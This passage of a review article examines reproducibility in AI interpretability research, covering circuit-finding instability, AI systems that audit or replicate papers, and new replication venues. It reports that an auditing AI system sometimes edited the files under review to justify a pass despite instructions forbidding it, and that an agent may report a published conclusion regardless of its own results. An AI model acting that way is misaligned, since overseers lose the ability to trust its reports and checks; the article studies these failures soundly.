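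A fixed program then summarized each circuit in a short statement, describing it as mainly in the early, middle or late layers and as sparse, moderate or distributed. Two randomly chosen combinations produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statements described a distributed circuit in the early layers (41.1% of the total) and a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5%).

The 73.2% figure counts disagreements about size as well as location. For location alone, 47.9% of the circuits were in the early layers, 43.6% in the late layers and 8.5% in the middle. Two circuits agree if both are early, both late or both in the middle, so the chance that they disagree is

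1 − (0.479² + 0.436² + 0.085²) = 0.573

The table shows how the rate changes under other conditions.

| What the statement describes | Circuits compared | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Location and size | All | 73.2% |
| Location and size | Scored by the same measure | 59.4% |
| Location | All | 57.3% |
| Location | Of the same size | 27.1% |
| Location | Random circuits of the same size | 38.2% |

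Much of the instability therefore comes from circuit size. At a fixed size, the circuits agree more often than random ones do, so the search finds something real. But more than a quarter of the pairs still place the origin of the behaviour in different parts of the network.

One possible defence is that the circuits perform the same computation in different ways. Mahale tested this by checking which sentences each circuit completed correctly. Two circuits often had similar overall accuracy, but which sentences one got right barely predicted which the other got right. This only partly answers the defence, because some of the circuits hardly worked. About a third had just ten of the network's 32,491 connections, and circuits of that size were right only about half the time. Many researchers would reject such a circuit whatever settings had produced it, so the flip rate probably overstates how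 much careful analysts would disagree.

Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance but studied only one model and one task, and had not yet run a planned replication on a second model. Few of the claims about world models and planning rely on this kind of automated search, so the percentages do not apply to them directly. The general problem still affects them. For example, the taxi network's compression score depended heavily on the distance to the destination.

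A result is more reliable if it holds up under different methods. The claims about Othello-GPT's board and about the line break in Gemma-3 27B each have support from more than one kind of intervention. Common benchmarks may also help. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a community-wide comparison of methods for finding circuits, which used the same tests for every team's method.

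### Checking papers by running them

Reviewers usually read a paper without running its code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that runs the code. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the code works and reproduces the reported numbers, and whether the findings extend to new models or data.

An audit of 30 pieces of interpretability research found that more than 90% had at least one failure of reproducibility, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion without enough support. However, AI agents had produced 20 of the 30, ten by repeating established studies and ten by answering open questions. Only the other ten were code repositories from papers by human researchers. Even if all 20 AI-made projects failed on reproducibility, a rate above 90% means that at least eight of the ten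 human ones did too.

A failure could be minor. The system ran three times, and a single negative verdict on any item of a checklist counted. Many failures were missing software packages or mismatched array sizes, some of which the AI researchers had fixed a few steps later. Others were more serious:

- An AI-made study concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance.
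- Another AI-made study reported a correlation of 0.66 from the first 20 examples without saying so. On the full data it was 0.72.
- A human-written repository lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper.

The system's judgements matched those of human experts more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found, plus 51 others. The experts were three of the study's authors, and each project was assessed by only one of them. In early runs, the system sometimes edited the files under review to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this.

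Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, had three AI systems design their own tests of claims from 16 recent interpretability papers. The systems saw only the claim to be tested, not the paper or its code. Human experts scored the team's own system, also called Mechanist, between 83% and 92% on handling data, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A system could get a different result from the original paper and still score well if it explained the difference plausibly, so these scores don't measure the share of claims that held up.

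The exercise also shows why a failed automated replication may be weak evidence against the original claim. One of the other systems often used up its budget dealing with missing software and unusual file layouts. Another used a different steering method from the one an experiment required. Bai and colleagues also point out that an AI agent may appear to replicate a famous claim because it already knows the published conclusion from its training data and reports it whatever its own experiment finds.

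The largest effort of this kind covered machine learning in general. In July and August 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, invited people to use coding agents to test papers from ICML, a major conference. According to Abubakar Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Only 266 papers, or 12%, were fully reproduced, but many of the rest had missing materials or were tested only at small scale. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single attempt can't settle whether a claim holds.

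### Places to publish a replication

Follow-up studies have been hard to publish because conferences mostly reward new methods and better scores. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) describes the harm of leaving flawed papers unchallenged, including the time later researchers waste building on them. Two venues opened tracks for such work in 2026.

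BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, launched a Reproducibility Challenge. The organisers ask participants to revisit a published result by doing one or more of the following: trying stronger baselines, removing parts of a method to find out which matter, testing other models and tasks, or measuring success differently. They welcome negative results as evidence of where a claim stops holding. In the call for papers, they limit submissions to six pages and encourage random baselines and effect sizes, which the audits also recommend. Jacopin wrote his stress test of rhyme planning for a reproducibility track.

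The second venue is NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It adopted the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started in 2018, as an official track for its December 2026 meeting in Sydney. In NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organisers say that the early editions were especially valuable for early-career researchers, and that a course at the University of Amsterdam built its curriculum around them. Authors must first get their study accepted by the journal TMLR through its normal review process.

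Most of the early claims about world models are too old for NeurIPS's reproducibility track. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* covers only papers that appeared in leading conferences and journals from 2025 onwards, which excludes the first studies of Othello, maps, chess and Sokoban. The Haiku study dates from 2025, but Anthropic published it on its own website, so it appears to be ineligible too. BlackboxNLP's call has no date cut-off.

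In both tracks, participants choose which results to examine. They will probably pick prominent or doubtful ones, so even a full list of outcomes would not give a replication rate for the field.

### Who does the checking

Much of the follow-up on world models and planning came from single-author studies by Nanda, Karvonen, Cruz, Barenholtz, Garg and Jacopin. One person can do this work because the networks are small or free to download. Several other follow-ups, including some on Othello, Sokoban and rhyme planning, involved people who had worked on the earlier results. These researchers know the details that a replication needs, but they may also still hold the assumptions that led to the first result.

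Whether a claim gets a thorough check seems to depend on access. Outsiders could probe, edit or retrain the Othello network, Leela, Llama-2 and the taxi networks because all of them were available. Guez and colleagues released only their Sokoban levels, but other teams could still train new networks on them. Interest matters too, since nobody has yet used interventions to test the claim about checkers or most of the claims about response planning.

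Released code is not always enough to rerun an experiment. In repositories by human researchers, Bai and colleagues found missing scripts and a notebook that would not open. One of the seven search options in Mahale's software failed on the standard task. A person needed more than three hours to check many of the human-written repositories, while the AI system needed about an hour. Faster checks could extend follow-up to less famous papers, if their authors release enough to run.

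Even if replication takes less labour, outsiders can't test the claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku directly, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights or the steering strengths it used. They can only look for the same mechanism in other models. If they find it, the claim applies to more than one model. If they don't, the difference may lie in the model, the transcoder or the settings, and the original claim about Haiku remains untested.
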